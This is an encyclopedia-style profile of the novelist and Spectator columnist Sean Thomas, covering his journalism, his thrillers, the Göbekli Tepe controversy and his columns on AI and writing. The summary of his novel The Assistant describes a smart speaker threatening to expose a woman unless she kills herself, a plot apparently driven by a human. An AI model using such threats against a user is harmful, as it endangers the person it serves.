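# Sean Thomas, British novelist, travel writer and columnist, and his writing on AI

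## Journalism, travel writing and the books under his own name

Sean Thomas (born 1963) is a British novelist who has worked as a journalist since the early 1980s. He writes bestselling thrillers under the pen names Tom Knox and S. K. Tremayne, and contributes often to The Spectator, a broadly conservative British weekly magazine of politics and culture. Its American and Australian editions reprint some of its articles. Thomas has written about artificial intelligence for the magazine since 2022, and also covers travel, archaeology, cheese and British politics. The Spectator's *Sean Thomas* page lists four columns on AI from September 2026.

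None of his published biographies mentions any training in computing, and his critics have noticed. In *Did AI write the French book of the year?*, a column of September 2026 in The Spectator, Thomas recalled the response to his announcement in January 2023 that AI would bring about the end of writing. Technical people told him that "as a mere hack" he could not possibly know anything about AI. The objection is partly fair, since nobody should go to Thomas to learn how a language model works. But he earns his living from prose, which generative AI (software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video on request) now produces in bulk. He also wrote about it early, for readers who mostly do not follow the field, and made dated predictions that anyone can now check. However, he is also a thriller writer and a practised provocateur, and readers who come to his columns on human extinction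 without knowing the earlier work will have trouble telling what he is predicting from what he has written for effect.

### Architecture school, men's magazines and newspapers

Thomas comes from Devon, in south-west England, according to Killer Reads' *Sean Thomas*, a short author biography. He went to University College London. The reference entry *Thomas, Sean 1963-* names only the university, but Times Higher Education's *Absolutely zonkers* (1996) calls him a graduate of the Bartlett, its school of architecture, so he presumably studied architecture or another subject taught there. The same item identifies him as the son of the novelist D. M. Thomas. He did not enjoy the school's doctrine. *Absolutely zonkers* quotes a passage about it from his first novel: "The Bartlett was a church with just one creed: Modernism." The passage is harshest on lecturers who revered Le Corbusier, the Swiss-French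 pioneer of modernist building.

By then he had been in print for years. According to *S. K. Tremayne*, a biography from his agency, 42mp, he started as a music journalist at 18 and moved on to politics, art, history and "anything anyone will pay me for". In *A lament for the lads' mags*, published in The Spectator in 2025, Thomas recalls working for years on FHM and Maxim, two of the British men's magazines known as "lads' mags", which relied on pictures of women, jokes and stunts. He helped to think up the captions, the gags and the "gonzo reportage". Gonzo is first-person reporting in which the reporter is a character, usually badly behaved, and the term also fits much of his later writing.

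The account of those years is Thomas's own, and it seems to conflict with another he has given. In a 2022 Spectator column on James Dyson's call for a return to the office, he says his entire experience of office life was four hours as a receptionist at a shipbroker's in the City of London, which sacked him by lunchtime. Both stories could be true if he worked for the magazines as a freelance from home, or he may have exaggerated one for comic effect. That is always possible with Thomas, which is a reason to look for a second source for his stories about himself.

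The newspapers he has written for are easier to confirm, though each biography lists a different selection. His publisher's page, HarperReach's *Tom Knox*, names The Times, the Guardian and the Daily Mail, and Killer Reads adds The Sunday Times. His agency credits him with award-winning travel journalism from 54 countries and all seven continents but doesn't name the awards.

### What he wrote for The Telegraph

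Thomas wrote for both the daily and Sunday Telegraph over a long period, though HarperReach's list and some other summaries of his career omit them. A Killer Reads biography, which mentions only his first novel and so probably dates from the late 1990s, credits him with recent work in The Sunday Telegraph. Fantastic Fiction's *Sean Thomas*, which dates from after his third novel of 2002, describes him as still writing for that paper. *Thomas, Sean 1963-* names the Daily Telegraph, and 42mp lists The Telegraph among the papers that ran his travel pieces.

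Thomas's most controversial Telegraph article was *Are atheists mentally ill?*, an opinion column from August 2013 that a religious website reprinted with his byline. He begins by dismissing some surveys that gave atheists higher IQs than believers, and asks instead who lives more intelligently. He cites research that students who take part in religious activities have better mental health, that believers with broken hips leave hospital sooner, and that believers drink less, give more to charity and are less likely to kill themselves. He concludes that human beings evolved to believe, so a person without faith lacks a faculty, much as a blind person does, and that atheism is "literally" a form of mental illness.

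The biologist Jerry Coyne replied on his blog within a day or so, in Why Evolution Is True's *Open season on atheists at the Torygraph* (2013). His main complaint was that Thomas never asks whether any religious belief is true. He added that the healthiest societies are the least religious, and that people can't make themselves believe in God to mend a hip. Coyne is right on all these points, but the worst gap is in the medical argument, where Thomas draws too large a conclusion from real findings. Even if every study holds up, they show that believers do better on average, which doesn't mean that atheists are sick. Churchgoers also get company and practical help from one another, which could account for much of the difference without atheists lacking any faculty.

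### Four books

Thomas published three novels and a memoir under his own name before he took up the pen names. André Deutsch published *Absent Fathers* in 1996. Its hero, a successful young currency dealer, has to change his life when he learns that his girlfriend is pregnant and that his small niece has permanent brain damage. According to Times Higher Education, the student scenes draw liberally on Thomas's time at the Bartlett.

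*Kissing England* (2000) follows three former schoolmates in their thirties, each in crisis: a consultant who thinks about little but sex, a heroin addict from the landed gentry, and a nine-to-five husband who suspects his wife of an affair. It won the Bad Sex in Fiction Award, which the Literary Review, a London books magazine, has given since 1993 for the year's worst sex scene "in an otherwise good novel". Thomas beat John Updike and Edward St Aubyn, among others, and BBC News' *Author has bad sex day* (2000) reported that Mick Jagger presented the prize. According to Outlook India's *Bad Sex Prize 2000*, Thomas called it an enormous honour, and the Literary Review's Auberon Waugh explained that foolish descriptions of sex are easy to find, "but they have to be funny as well".

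*The Cheek Perforation Dance* (2002) is a courtroom novel. Patrick, a club owner, is accused of raping his former girlfriend Rebecca, and the story of their affair comes out during his trial at the Old Bailey. In a Guardian review, Phil Daoust admired the "tough but tender prose" and called the book a gripping "whodun-what", but found the two leads crushing bores.

The memoir, *Millions of Women Are Waiting to Meet You* (2006), grew out of an editor's request for an article about internet dating, then still a novelty. HarperReach says it has been translated into eight languages. Publishers Weekly wrote that "the overall result is too much Thomas and not enough Internet." That may be harsh, since a memoir is supposed to be about its author, but it also applies to his journalism. When an editor sends him to look at something new, he often writes about himself as well.

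### How he builds a column

Most of his pieces open with a scene in which Thomas appears, often in the present tense. In one he is lying in a château bedroom in Schengen, the Luxembourg village that gave its name to Europe's open borders. In another he is in Colombo, looking over a rooftop pool at the sea and considering another crab curry. In a third he is at a very expensive hotel in southern Thailand, growing suspicious of a peasant who has not moved for two hours. He includes a provocation in the scene, which may be a rude question or a flat statement that many readers will reject. He then makes a large claim about a country, an art or the human species, and supports it with a series of examples. He undercuts the seriousness with a joke, quite often at his own expense.

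The order of these parts varies, and the joke can come anywhere. Editors usually write the headlines in British journalism, so the body of a column is better evidence of what he thinks than the title is. Its parts still deserve different treatment. The scene is reporting, and he was usually there. Most of the examples can be checked. The large claim often includes a small hedge, such as "might" or "maybe", which is easy to miss in his fast prose.

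On 8 May 2022 The Spectator published Thomas's report from Karahan Tepe, *Is an unknown, extraordinarily ancient civilisation buried under eastern Turkey?* Karahan Tepe is a Stone Age site in eastern Turkey, one of a group of hills called the Tas Tepeler, or "stone hills", where archaeologists are digging up carved pillars and chambers that seem to be older than farming. The report was the magazine's second most popular article of the year, and the editors reprinted it as *Most-read 2022*.

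Thomas opens by describing himself staring at a dozen eight-foot stone penises. A carved head stares at them too, with an expression he takes for disapproval. He then names the place and gives its age, first as "130 centuries" and a few lines later as 11,000 to 13,000 years, so the first figure is the top of the range. He compares this with the ages of Stonehenge (5,000 years) and the Great Pyramid (4,500), then suggests that the stones "might just be the greatest archaeological revelation in the history of humankind".

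Thomas did proper reporting for the piece. He had visited the sister site, Göbekli Tepe, in 2006, when there were no other tourists and his taxi driver had never heard of it. Klaus Schmidt, the German archaeologist in charge, told him that the site was unique, that it had no houses, and that hunter-gatherers had first gathered there to worship and only later taken up farming to feed the crowd. Sixteen years later Necmi Karul of Istanbul University, who directs the digs across the region, showed him similar sites and told him of evidence that people had lived there. Thomas tells readers that this picture is very different from Schmidt's. He also returns to "a temple in Eden", a phrase of Schmidt's that he had used in earlier articles. He writes that it caused some controversy because people took it literally, when Schmidt had meant it as allegory.

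Thomas is less reliable when he reasons on his own. He thinks it almost impossible that the builders could have planned such places without writing. But the builders of Stonehenge, his own yardstick a few paragraphs earlier, had no writing either, and the oldest writing that archaeologists have found is some five thousand years younger than Karahan Tepe. When he asks Karul whether the builders could write, Karul shrugs and does not know. "Your guess is literally as good as the expert's," Thomas tells the reader, before offering his own guess of a whole religious civilisation that nobody knew about. Karul's uncertainty does not make their guesses equally good, because Karul had dug perhaps 1 per cent of the site and knew how little that was.

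Thomas treats the question of who buried the stones similarly. Schmidt believed that the builders had filled in Göbekli Tepe themselves. Thomas reports that sceptics attribute the rubble to thousands of years of erosion, but he rejects their explanation and says that people "definitely and purposely" buried Karahan Tepe. His evidence is that Karul's team could remove the fill so quickly. Loose rubble may come out quickly however it got there. Karul may well have better grounds, but Thomas does not give them. When experts are uncertain, he chooses the most dramatic explanation available, and he has much more opportunity to do this when he writes about AI, where experts disagree about almost everything that matters.

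The second piece, The Spectator's *We need a way to punish architects* (17 February 2026), is a straightforward opinion column. Thomas begins with his own career. He has a new thriller out that week, and if readers hate it, his publishers will probably drop him. He thinks this is right, because the careers of people with enviable creative jobs should depend on public approval, but he says architects' careers do not. His example is Belgrove House, a new block opposite King's Cross station in London. He compares it to a hotel buffet plate piled up by an idiot, then to a string of famous flops, and then to *Absent Fathers*, which sold so poorly that a computer sent him a cheque for zero pounds and zero pence.

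Thomas claims that an architect who puts up a hideous building pays "no price at all" and probably gets a prize for it. The Tricorn Centre in Portsmouth won a Civic Trust award in 1967 and was demolished in 2004. Salford's Centenary Building won the first Stirling Prize, Britain's best-known architecture award, in 1996, and was due for demolition some thirty years later. He also cites a prize-winning school in Pimlico and a Gateshead car park that was praised after its demolition. These are good examples, but he chose them to fit his claim. He does not count the prize-winners that people kept and came to like, such as the London tower known as the Gherkin, which won the Stirling Prize in 2004. Nor does he show that no architect ever lost work over a bad building. His narrower point is reasonable, that a reader can throw away a bad novel, while everybody who walks down the Euston Road has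 to look at Belgrove House for decades.

Thomas names the four leading partners of the firm responsible, AHMM, and prints a reply from one of them, Simon Allford, who calls the building a landmark and the row "fast fading social media outrage". He does not mention that he went to architecture school himself, though the quarrel plainly goes back to it. A 2022 column, *Rebuild our cities*, opens with a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about German visitors to Derby who apologise for what they suppose the Luftwaffe did to the city. By 2026 he wants penalties. He suggests putting the partners in a modern version of the stocks, or sending them to Rockall, an uninhabited rock in the Atlantic, to design toilets. His favourite idea is to make them share a cheap flat for life, with a view of Belgrove House from every room. He spends the whole column working up to the serious question of how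 a city might make architects answer to the people who have to look at their buildings, but offers only the flat as an answer.

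## The thrillers written as Tom Knox and S. K. Tremayne

The thriller that Thomas had out in the week of his column on architects was presumably *The Wrecker's Girl* (2026), his fifteenth novel. Eleven of the other fourteen came out under pen names. He changes his name when he changes genre, and he lists the genres in his August 2025 Spectator column, *The 2020s are too far-fetched for fiction*. He says he once wrote "Dan Brown-style romps" in which handsome academics chase the Holy Grail. He then turned to domestic noir, crime fiction in which the danger comes from inside the home, with sad women on Scottish isles, and after that he briefly wrote erotic chillers. His order is slightly wrong, since the erotic novel came out three years before the first of the domestic noir. At the time of the column he was moving on to a cross between folk horror and the psychological thriller, and *The Wrecker's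 Girl* seems to be the first of these.

| Pen name | Kind of book | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Knox | Archaeological and religious thrillers | *The Genesis Secret* (2009), *The Marks of Cain* (2010), *Bible of the Dead* (2011), *The Babylon Rite* (2012), *The Deceit* (2013) |
| A. J. Molloy | Erotic thriller | *The Story of X* (2012) |
| S. K. Tremayne | Domestic noir | *The Ice Twins* (2015), *The Fire Child* (2016), *Just Before I Died* (2018), *The Assistant* (2019), *The Drowning Hour* (2022) |

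A new pen name helps readers know what kind of book they are buying, and it also lets critics treat a novelist as a newcomer. Publishers Weekly's review of the first Knox thriller, *The Genesis Secret*, calls it a "well-paced debut", though Thomas had already published three novels. On its page for Tremayne's *The Assistant* (2020), HarperCollins still quotes The Times calling *The Ice Twins* "a notable debut", though it was his tenth novel. By his own account, *The Story of X*, roughly his ninth, had failed in Britain and America, and few readers of *The Ice Twins* can have known that.

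The Knox pseudonym was never much of a secret, and the American publisher of *The Genesis Secret* identifies Knox as the journalist Sean Thomas. Tremayne was a more careful disguise. The initials hide the author's sex, and the HarperCollins biography gives four facts about Tremayne without using "he" or "she". In 2015 the Guardian included Thomas in an article on male writers who conceal their sex to attract women readers. Thomas jokes about it in *How I'd write Covid* (2021), saying he has "investigated" his "feminine side" and now writes about sensitive people trapped on drizzly islands.

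### From Göbekli Tepe to *The Genesis Secret*

The first Knox novel grew out of Thomas's visit to Göbekli Tepe as a reporter in 2006. Andrew Collins, a writer on ancient mysteries who had been there two years earlier, says in *Andrew Collins Newsletter Vol. 12 No. 1* (2009) that he gave Thomas directions. Collins dates their first contact to 2007, which can't be right, because the online magazine The First Post published Thomas's *Digging for Gobekli Tepe* in October 2006.

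The article is short and excited. Thomas stands above the dig while workmen uncover a stone reptile, and he announces that Schmidt believes the carving has connections with the Garden of Eden. In his account, historians have long wondered whether the Eden story is a folk memory of people giving up hunting and gathering, which had left them plenty of leisure, for the harder work of farming. Biologists trace einkorn, an early wheat, to this part of Turkey, and people seem to have first domesticated pigs about 60 miles away. Genesis mentions the nearby town of Harran, and the region has rivers and mountains, as Eden does in the Bible. Around 8000 BC, when farming had begun to turn a rich landscape into a dustbowl, somebody buried the temple.

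A longer version, Thomas's *Gobekli Tepe* (2007), followed in Fortean Times, a British magazine about strange phenomena. It has the same evidence and more atmosphere. The workmen on the hot hillside remind Thomas of the opening scenes of *The Exorcist*. At the end he asks Schmidt why hunter-gatherers would take enormous trouble to bury the place. Schmidt shrugs and says that they don't know, and Thomas writes that those words can be the most exciting of all.

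*The Genesis Secret* begins with a British reporter, Rob Luttrell, who has barely survived a suicide bombing in Iraq and is sent on what should be an easy assignment at Göbekli Tepe. He learns that someone deliberately buried the site 10,000 years ago and wants to know why. The locals put an Aramaic curse on the diggers, and Franz Breitner, the German archaeologist who discovered the site, is impaled on a pole, perhaps deliberately. A Scotland Yard detective investigating a series of grisly murders in Britain finds a link between the victims and the dig.

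HarperCollins published Knox's *The Genesis Secret* on 5 March 2009 and recommended it to fans of Dan Brown. The secret of the title concerns the origins of religion. Thomas uses the plot to speculate about how Judaism, Christianity and Islam arose, looking for causes in human genes and in how early societies lived, with special attention to sacrifice. The book became an international bestseller and was translated into 21 languages.

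Thomas says in Killer Reads' *We get up close and personal in an interview with Tom Knox!* that he researched the book by going to almost every location in it, from Dublin to Tel Aviv. He missed the Isle of Man because he ran out of time, and Lalesh in Iraq because it was too dangerous. The later Knox thrillers cover just as wide a range of places. *The Marks of Cain* connects the Cagots, an outcast minority of the Basque Country, with German colonial rule in Namibia, and *Bible of the Dead* moves from the Khmer Rouge to the cave paintings of France.

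### The archaeologists' complaint

Around the time the novel came out, the Daily Mail ran a feature on Göbekli Tepe by "Tom Knox". In *Göbekli Tepe*, a Daily Grail blogger describes noticing how closely it resembled the Fortean Times article by Sean Thomas, and starting to suspect plagiarism before realising that they were the same man. The blogger took the feature as promotion for the novel. That seems fair, since Thomas had used his pen name for fiction to publish what readers would take as archaeological news about the novel's setting.

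The German Archaeological Institute (DAI), Schmidt's employer, objected to a newspaper article, presumably this one, and to the novel. It said that both relied on "a falsified version of an interview" with Schmidt and distorted the institute's scientific work. Eric Cline, an American archaeologist, reported the complaint in October 2009 in an essay about the distortion of archaeology. In an extract in BiblePlaces' *Cline on the Distortion of Archaeology* (2009), he argues that the media feature amazing finds prominently and give later rebuttals little or no attention. This case supports his argument, since *The Genesis Secret* sold around the world and few of its buyers will have seen an essay on a biblical studies website.

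Thomas's two earlier articles suggest that "falsified" is too strong a word, at least for what he wrote up to 2007. In the first he tells readers that Schmidt believes in a connection with Eden, but he quotes no remark from Schmidt that mentions Eden. In the second, published five months later in Fortean Times, Thomas draws the conclusion himself, putting "all the jigsaw pieces together" in the back of a taxi. Schmidt does describe the ancient landscape as "a paradisical place", with a twinkle in his eye. But when the two men discuss Eden over tea, Schmidt is adamant that it is just a theory, if an intriguing one, and says the site is "important enough without any speculations". So the first article overstated what Schmidt thought, and the second corrected it without saying so, two years before the novel and the Mail feature.

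Thomas has come closest to replying in the Karahan Tepe article, where he remarks that people took Schmidt's "temple in Eden" too literally. Schmidt may have used the phrase, but the 2006 article quotes it without naming a speaker, and in the 2007 article Thomas himself concludes that Göbekli Tepe is arguably a temple in the Garden of Eden. Schmidt died in 2014. On the DAI's blog, his colleagues quote him as saying, "Just don't call it the Garden of Eden."

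Thomas was not alone in making the connection. The German magazine Der Spiegel ran a cover story on the same idea in 2006. In Smithsonian magazine's *Andrew Curry on "The World's First Temple?"*, Curry, a journalist who visited the dig, explains that Muslims regard Adam as a prophet. When the Turkish media picked up the story, Schmidt came under a lot of pressure to stop digging at "Adam's birthplace". He was careful to tell Curry that the area had been a very nice place to live but was not literally paradise. After that, the institute could hardly treat another Eden story as harmless, even one tied to a thriller.

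The excavation team has since answered the Eden theory in detail. Genesis names four rivers, but only the Tigris and Euphrates are familiar names in the region, and Göbekli Tepe has no water source of its own. The builders carved the snakes that enthusiasts cite, but they also carved scorpions, foxes, vultures, cranes and boars. The biggest problem is the date, since according to the DAI nobody wrote the Eden story down until about 9,000 years after the period of the enclosures.

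Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Thomas, who doesn't rely on the snakes and who calls the story an allegory, so he doesn't need all four rivers. The gap of 9,000 years does count against him, because a folk memory would have had to survive it without writing, and he gives no reason to think that one could. His method here is closer to plotting than to archaeology. In his 2025 column in The Spectator, he explains that a thriller writer who puts the Holy Grail in a jungle has to supply a reason for it to be there, such as conquistadors. The reason only has to keep the reader going. The wheat, the pigs, Harran and the mountains all work well for that purpose, but none of them is evidence that anyone remembered Göbekli Tepe.

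### *The Ice Twins*

In *The Ice Twins*, Thomas's biggest success, Sarah and Angus Moorcroft lose Lydia, one of their identical twin daughters, in an accident. A year later, the family is about to leave London for a tiny Scottish island near Skye when the other girl, Kirstie, says she is really Lydia, which would mean her parents have been mourning the wrong child. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, so the parents could not use an ordinary DNA test to find out which daughter survived.

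Reviewers seem to have liked the book, judging by the praise HarperCollins quotes on its page for Tremayne's later novel. The Sunday Times said it had "one of the cleverest endings of recent thrillers", and The Spectator, where Thomas is now a regular contributor, called it "magnificently creepy". Because publishers select favourable reviews, sales are better evidence of the book's reception. It entered the Sunday Times top ten in February 2015 and the Dutch top ten in March. In Germany, under the title *Eisige Schwestern*, it reached Der Spiegel's bestseller list in May and spent fifteen weeks in the top ten. The television presenters Richard Madeley and Judy Finnigan chose it for their autumn book club, and in September the paperback reached number one on the Sunday Times list.

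In January 2019 *The Ice Twins* won a Silver award from Nielsen, the company that tracks British book sales, for selling 250,000 copies in the United Kingdom. It has appeared in at least 30 languages, compared with 21 for *The Genesis Secret*. The Hollywood Reporter announced in February 2016 that the screenwriter Isaac Adamson would adapt it for the cinema, but no film seems to have come out in the ten years since. *The Fire Child*, the second Tremayne novel, also made the German top ten, in January 2017.

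### *The Assistant*

The fourth Tremayne novel bears on Thomas's later subject, AI. Jo Ferguson, a newly divorced journalist, moves almost rent-free into her friend Tabitha's luxurious flat in north London. The heating and lights are run by Electra, a talking home assistant similar to Amazon's Alexa. Jo sometimes turns to it for company, and late one night it tells her, "I know what you did."

According to the review in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Jo and Tabitha once passed some pills to a young man at the Glastonbury festival, and the pills killed him. Electra threatens to expose this unless Jo kills herself. Jo can't expect anyone to believe her, and she has reason to doubt her own mind, because her father's schizophrenia began when he thought the television was talking to him. Electra can also imitate voices. Jo works out what is going on when she sees a handwritten inscription in a book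 of Sylvia Plath's poems.

Dawn's reviewer takes all this as a battle with "malevolent artificial intelligence" and draws the moral that AI need not rule us. A reader reviewing *The Assistant* on NetGalley thought it obvious that there would be "someone human behind the errant tech", called it "not quite a story of robotic rebellion", and found the reveal a little disappointing. The NetGalley reader seems to describe the book better, since Dawn's own review mentions that one of Jo's friends turns out to have betrayed her terribly, and handwriting is a clue to a person. If so, the plot is an old one, in which somebody tries to convince a woman that she is going mad. Thomas uses a speaker where the husband in the play *Gaslight* (1938) uses flickering lamps.

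The novel shows that by 2019, three years before his first columns on AI, Thomas had noticed that people were putting microphones in their living rooms and confiding in them. He also saw that a lonely person might come to depend on a voice that could be used against her. Electra's conversation was the fanciful part, since the speakers then on sale were mostly good for short commands. Ordinary chatbots can now keep up that kind of talk for hours. The novel hardly counts as a successful prediction, because Thomas needed a talking machine for his plot and did not say when anyone would build one.

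The story also has little about machines with aims of their own, or about AI that can outthink people in general. A writer of domestic noir has to find a threat inside the house, and in 2019 a smart speaker was an obvious candidate. In August 2025, in the Spectator column in which he lists his genres, Thomas complained that respected AI researchers were warning of human extinction within five years while nearly everyone was indifferent. The danger they described does not depend on a human villain like the story's treacherous friend, who has access to the speaker.

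## AI in his columns from 2022: pictures, writing and jobs

Thomas seems to have begun writing about AI with a quiz. *Can you tell which of these artworks was created by a computer?*, from about April 2022, shows readers four paintings that look like the work of Wassily Kandinsky, the Russian pioneer of abstract art. A computer made more than one of them, and Thomas promises the answer at the end. The program was Dall-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions and had just been announced by the American company OpenAI. The quiz is a good way to start, because readers who guess wrong can hardly call the program useless. But the choice of Kandinsky made the test easy to pass, because abstract paintings have no hands or faces to get wrong and readers can't judge brushwork in a magazine.

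By the end of the summer, Thomas was writing about a newer program. In *I've seen the future of AI art – and it's terrifying*, he reported that the British company Stability AI had launched a model trained on several billion images, "like a lean greyhound given fillet steak". He thought it had overtaken Dall-E 2 after only about four months.

He made his first dated forecast on 10 December 2022, apparently in a travel piece about rock art in northern Australia, which The Spectator includes on its *Artificial intelligence* page. He wrote that humanity might meet its first non-human intellect in 2023, perhaps in the first months, and perhaps in GPT-4, OpenAI's next language model. He said it would be true AI or "something so close to it that any caveats will appear quite trivial". GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so his timing was good, although people who followed the field were expecting it.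 The rest of the forecast is very hard to disprove, because he can judge for himself which caveats are trivial.

### A regular subject from 2024

| Year | Columns on AI (at least) | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | Picture generators, the coming of GPT-4 |
| 2023 | 3 | The end of writing, making friends with AI, whether people will worship it |
| 2024 | 10 | Artists, musicians, editors, podcasters, AI agents, the head of OpenAI |
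| 2025 | 6 | Censored chatbots, chatbot companions, driverless taxis, live translation, antiques, lawyers |
| 2026 | 9 | AI pornography, machine consciousness, fiction, chess, human extinction |

The table counts columns whose headline or opening is about AI and leaves out podcasts. The 2023 figure covers only the beginning and end of the year, and the column about worship may date from January 2024. The 2025 columns on taxis and translating headphones are borderline, and without them the count for that year is four.

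Thomas began writing about AI more often in early 2024. He published seven columns on it between about February and June, and remarks in one of them that he writes about AI for the magazine "a lot". In September 2026 he said he had been playing with AI for six years, so he must have started around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, two years before his first columns on AI.

Thomas soon moved from pictures to other arts. In *Now AI is coming for musicians* he makes a song with AI and can't get the chorus out of his head for an hour. In *AI is coming for artists* he says he had always thought the idea of a human war on thinking machines, as in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, was fanciful, but had lately begun to wonder.

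### "All writing is an algorithm"

The column he returns to most is *AI is the end of writing*, from January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argues that all writing is an algorithm, by which he means "a process or set of rules to be followed" in solving a problem. Because computers are good at algorithms, he concludes that they will learn to write anything if they are given enough text.

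Thomas starts with the nursery rhyme *Mary Had a Little Lamb*, which follows rules of metre, rhyme and syntax that ChatGPT could already manage. When he asked for a funny poem that made either Harry or Meghan a cat, it rhymed "Meghan" with "shenanigan". Gerard Manley Hopkins, a Victorian poet, is much harder to imitate because he borrowed from cynghanedd, a Welsh style with strict patterns of consonants and stress. Thomas admits that ChatGPT couldn't match Hopkins, but he sees no reason why a successor shouldn't, since Hopkins also followed rules, including unwritten ones such as avoiding cliché. He then turns to thrillers, his own field. He learned the rules about pace, villains and revealing hidden information from handbooks and on the job, and he regards Agatha Christie's *And Then There Were None* as a mathematical puzzle.

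The claim about algorithms is the weak part of the argument. "Avoid cliché" is only loosely a rule, because it doesn't tell a poet or a computer which phrase to use instead. But the conclusion could still be right. A language model learns from examples, so it might learn to write a good thriller even if no human could state the rules for one.

Thomas reports two main objections. Writers told him that human creation is unique, and technical people told him that AI was "just a glorified next-word-predictor". A chatbot does produce sentences roughly by predicting the next word, as Thomas had said in the original column, where he calls it autocomplete. But this sets no obvious limit on the quality of its writing. To predict the last page of a detective story well, a program has to keep track of the clues. Human creation may well be unique, but that protects a writer's income only if readers can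 tell the difference and will pay for it.

His forecast is an order of losses:

1. Essays, PhDs and other academic writing go first, while fan fiction and self-published novels are "instantly doomed".
2. Low-level journalism, copywriting, marketing, legal prose and technical writing follow.
3. High-level journalism goes next, with genre fiction, history, biography and drama.
4. Eventually a computer will be able to write something like James Joyce's *Ulysses*, "only better", from a one-line request.

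Thomas thinks memoir and travel writing might survive, because a computer can't go to war or drink mojitos in the Maldives, and that some readers might keep buying human prose as they buy rough handmade pottery. He has earned money from both memoir and travel writing, but he makes no exception for his thrillers. Apart from "instantly", the forecast gives almost no timing, so it is hard to prove wrong.

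### How the forecast has done

In *Is the end of writing finally upon us?*, from May 2026, Thomas quotes the forecast and says he stands by "every word", although he has changed a few. He originally wrote that a computer would one day "be able to write" something like *Ulysses*, but he now quotes himself as saying that it "will write" such a book. He concedes that his critics were "half right", since most AI writing in 2023 was rubbish, but says they forgot that it would improve.

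Many of them did forget, but self-publishing has survived and filled up with machine-assisted books. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) mentions Coral Hart, a romance author who boasted of using AI to write and self-publish 200 books under 21 pen names. Beginners now have to compete with authors like her. Howey, a novelist who did very well out of self-publishing, says in *The End of an Era* that AI now writes about as well as people do, or at least well enough to cause confusion. He puts his own success down partly to luck, because he finished his first novel in 2009, two years after Amazon launched the Kindle.

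AI has taken over less of high-level journalism. Kavanagh (2026), in *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*, describes a freelance reviewer who admitted using AI after a reader noticed that his review shared phrases and whole paragraphs with one in the Guardian. The New York Times had still commissioned a human, and he said he was hugely embarrassed, which he would have had no reason to be if AI had really taken over reviewing.

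There is less evidence on incomes, and most of it comes from asking authors. In November 2025 Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge published *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, which includes a survey of 258 British novelists. Of these, 39 per cent said that generative AI had already reduced their income, for example because they had lost other work that supports their fiction, and 51 per cent thought it likely to replace their work entirely. Worried novelists may have been more likely to answer, and nobody checked the answers against royalty statements. The loss of side jobs fits the order Thomas predicted fairly well, since he expected copywriting to go before novels.

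Some established novelists are gloomy too. Lionel Shriver, who is taking money from the AI company Anthropic for the use of her books, says that the company is buying her off and that she is helping to replace herself. She asks herself why she shouldn't let ChatGPT write her next book, and answers that, for now, she might get caught.

So far Thomas has been right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed, at least for the forms he called instantly doomed. His claim about *Ulysses* is untested and would be hard to test, because people don't agree on what would count as better.

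### Two disputed prize-winners

In May and September 2026 Thomas cited accusations against prize-winning authors as evidence that he had been right. Both accusations began when people suspected that AI had written the work.

The earlier dispute was over the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes a huge debate over whether the named author wrote the story. Thomas declines to repeat the name and says he feels sorry for the man. He considers AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, the weakest evidence because they are "highly unreliable". He puts more weight on the author's earlier poetry, which he thinks unremarkable, and sudden enthusiasm for AI on LinkedIn. His best evidence is the style, which is full of similes that stop making sense when a reader thinks about them, such as a walk that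 turns benches into men. But people also write bad similes, and he accepts that "we simply cannot know" without a confession or the author's prompts.

Leith, The Spectator's literary editor, also criticised the prose. In *AI paranoia has come for fiction*, he quotes a judge's praise for the story's "quiet authority" and asks whether it really had any. He says AI is very good at producing the portentous "fine writing" that such critics pretend to like, which would be a problem for the judges whoever wrote the story.

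Thomas may be too hard on the detectors. Ian Leslie reports in his newsletter that one of them classed every winning story since 2012 as human, except for one from 2025 and three from 2026. The prize has about five regional winners a year, so more than fifty of those stories are older than ChatGPT. The detector flagged none of these, so it probably flags fewer than one in twenty human stories of this kind, unless its makers trained it on the same stories. That rate is good, but a false alarm could still ruin somebody. In *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, O'Sullivan objects to a world in which a detector screenshot and a social media post are enough to name a writer as a fraud.

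*Did AI write the French book of the year?* covers a second case, a novel by a Haitian-born poet in Quebec about a schoolteacher who flees the gangs of Port-au-Prince. The novel had sold nearly 35,000 copies in France in five weeks. On the day it won the Fnac prize, judged by 400 booksellers and 400 members of the Fnac chain, an anonymous account on X said that Pangram, an AI detector, had found it almost entirely machine-made. Thomas writes, "I told you so." The author has denied using AI.

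In May he had called detectors highly unreliable. In September he calls Pangram the best on the market, though he says nobody should be convicted on it alone. His "other evidence" also comes from Pangram. A blogger ran 20 of the author's texts from 2010 to 2017 through it, and 14 came back as human, six as mixed and none as AI. The lack of any AI result helps to answer the argument that the software was reacting to the author's creolised French. But no chatbot could write literary French in 2017, so the six mixed results, almost a third of the total, must be mistakes. 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reports that different detectors contradicted one another on the novel.

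Better evidence came after his column. The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's top literary prize, dropped the novel from its longlist within days. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) quotes the academy as saying the book was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI. According to The Citizen's *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* (2026), the author said he was assembling a file to prove he had written it. Glorieux's *Allégations d'IA* (2026) reports that he had given up by 17 October. Four days later, his Canadian publisher, Boréal, ended its relationship with him.

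Boréal relied on traces of AI in the novel's file metadata, which is a hidden record of how someone made or edited a document. In *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* (2026), Legouge treats these traces as important new evidence but points out that they don't show exactly what the AI did. Boréal itself says it could not establish how AI was used and that there may never be a definitive answer (Entangled Text, *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author*, 2026). Someone who writes a novel without AI and then asks a chatbot to fix the commas might leave traces too.

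De Vignemont (2026), in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box*, focuses on the accusers and argues that their campaign, which seemed to defend literary honesty, had a different purpose. She may be right about their motives, but an accusation made out of malice can still be true.

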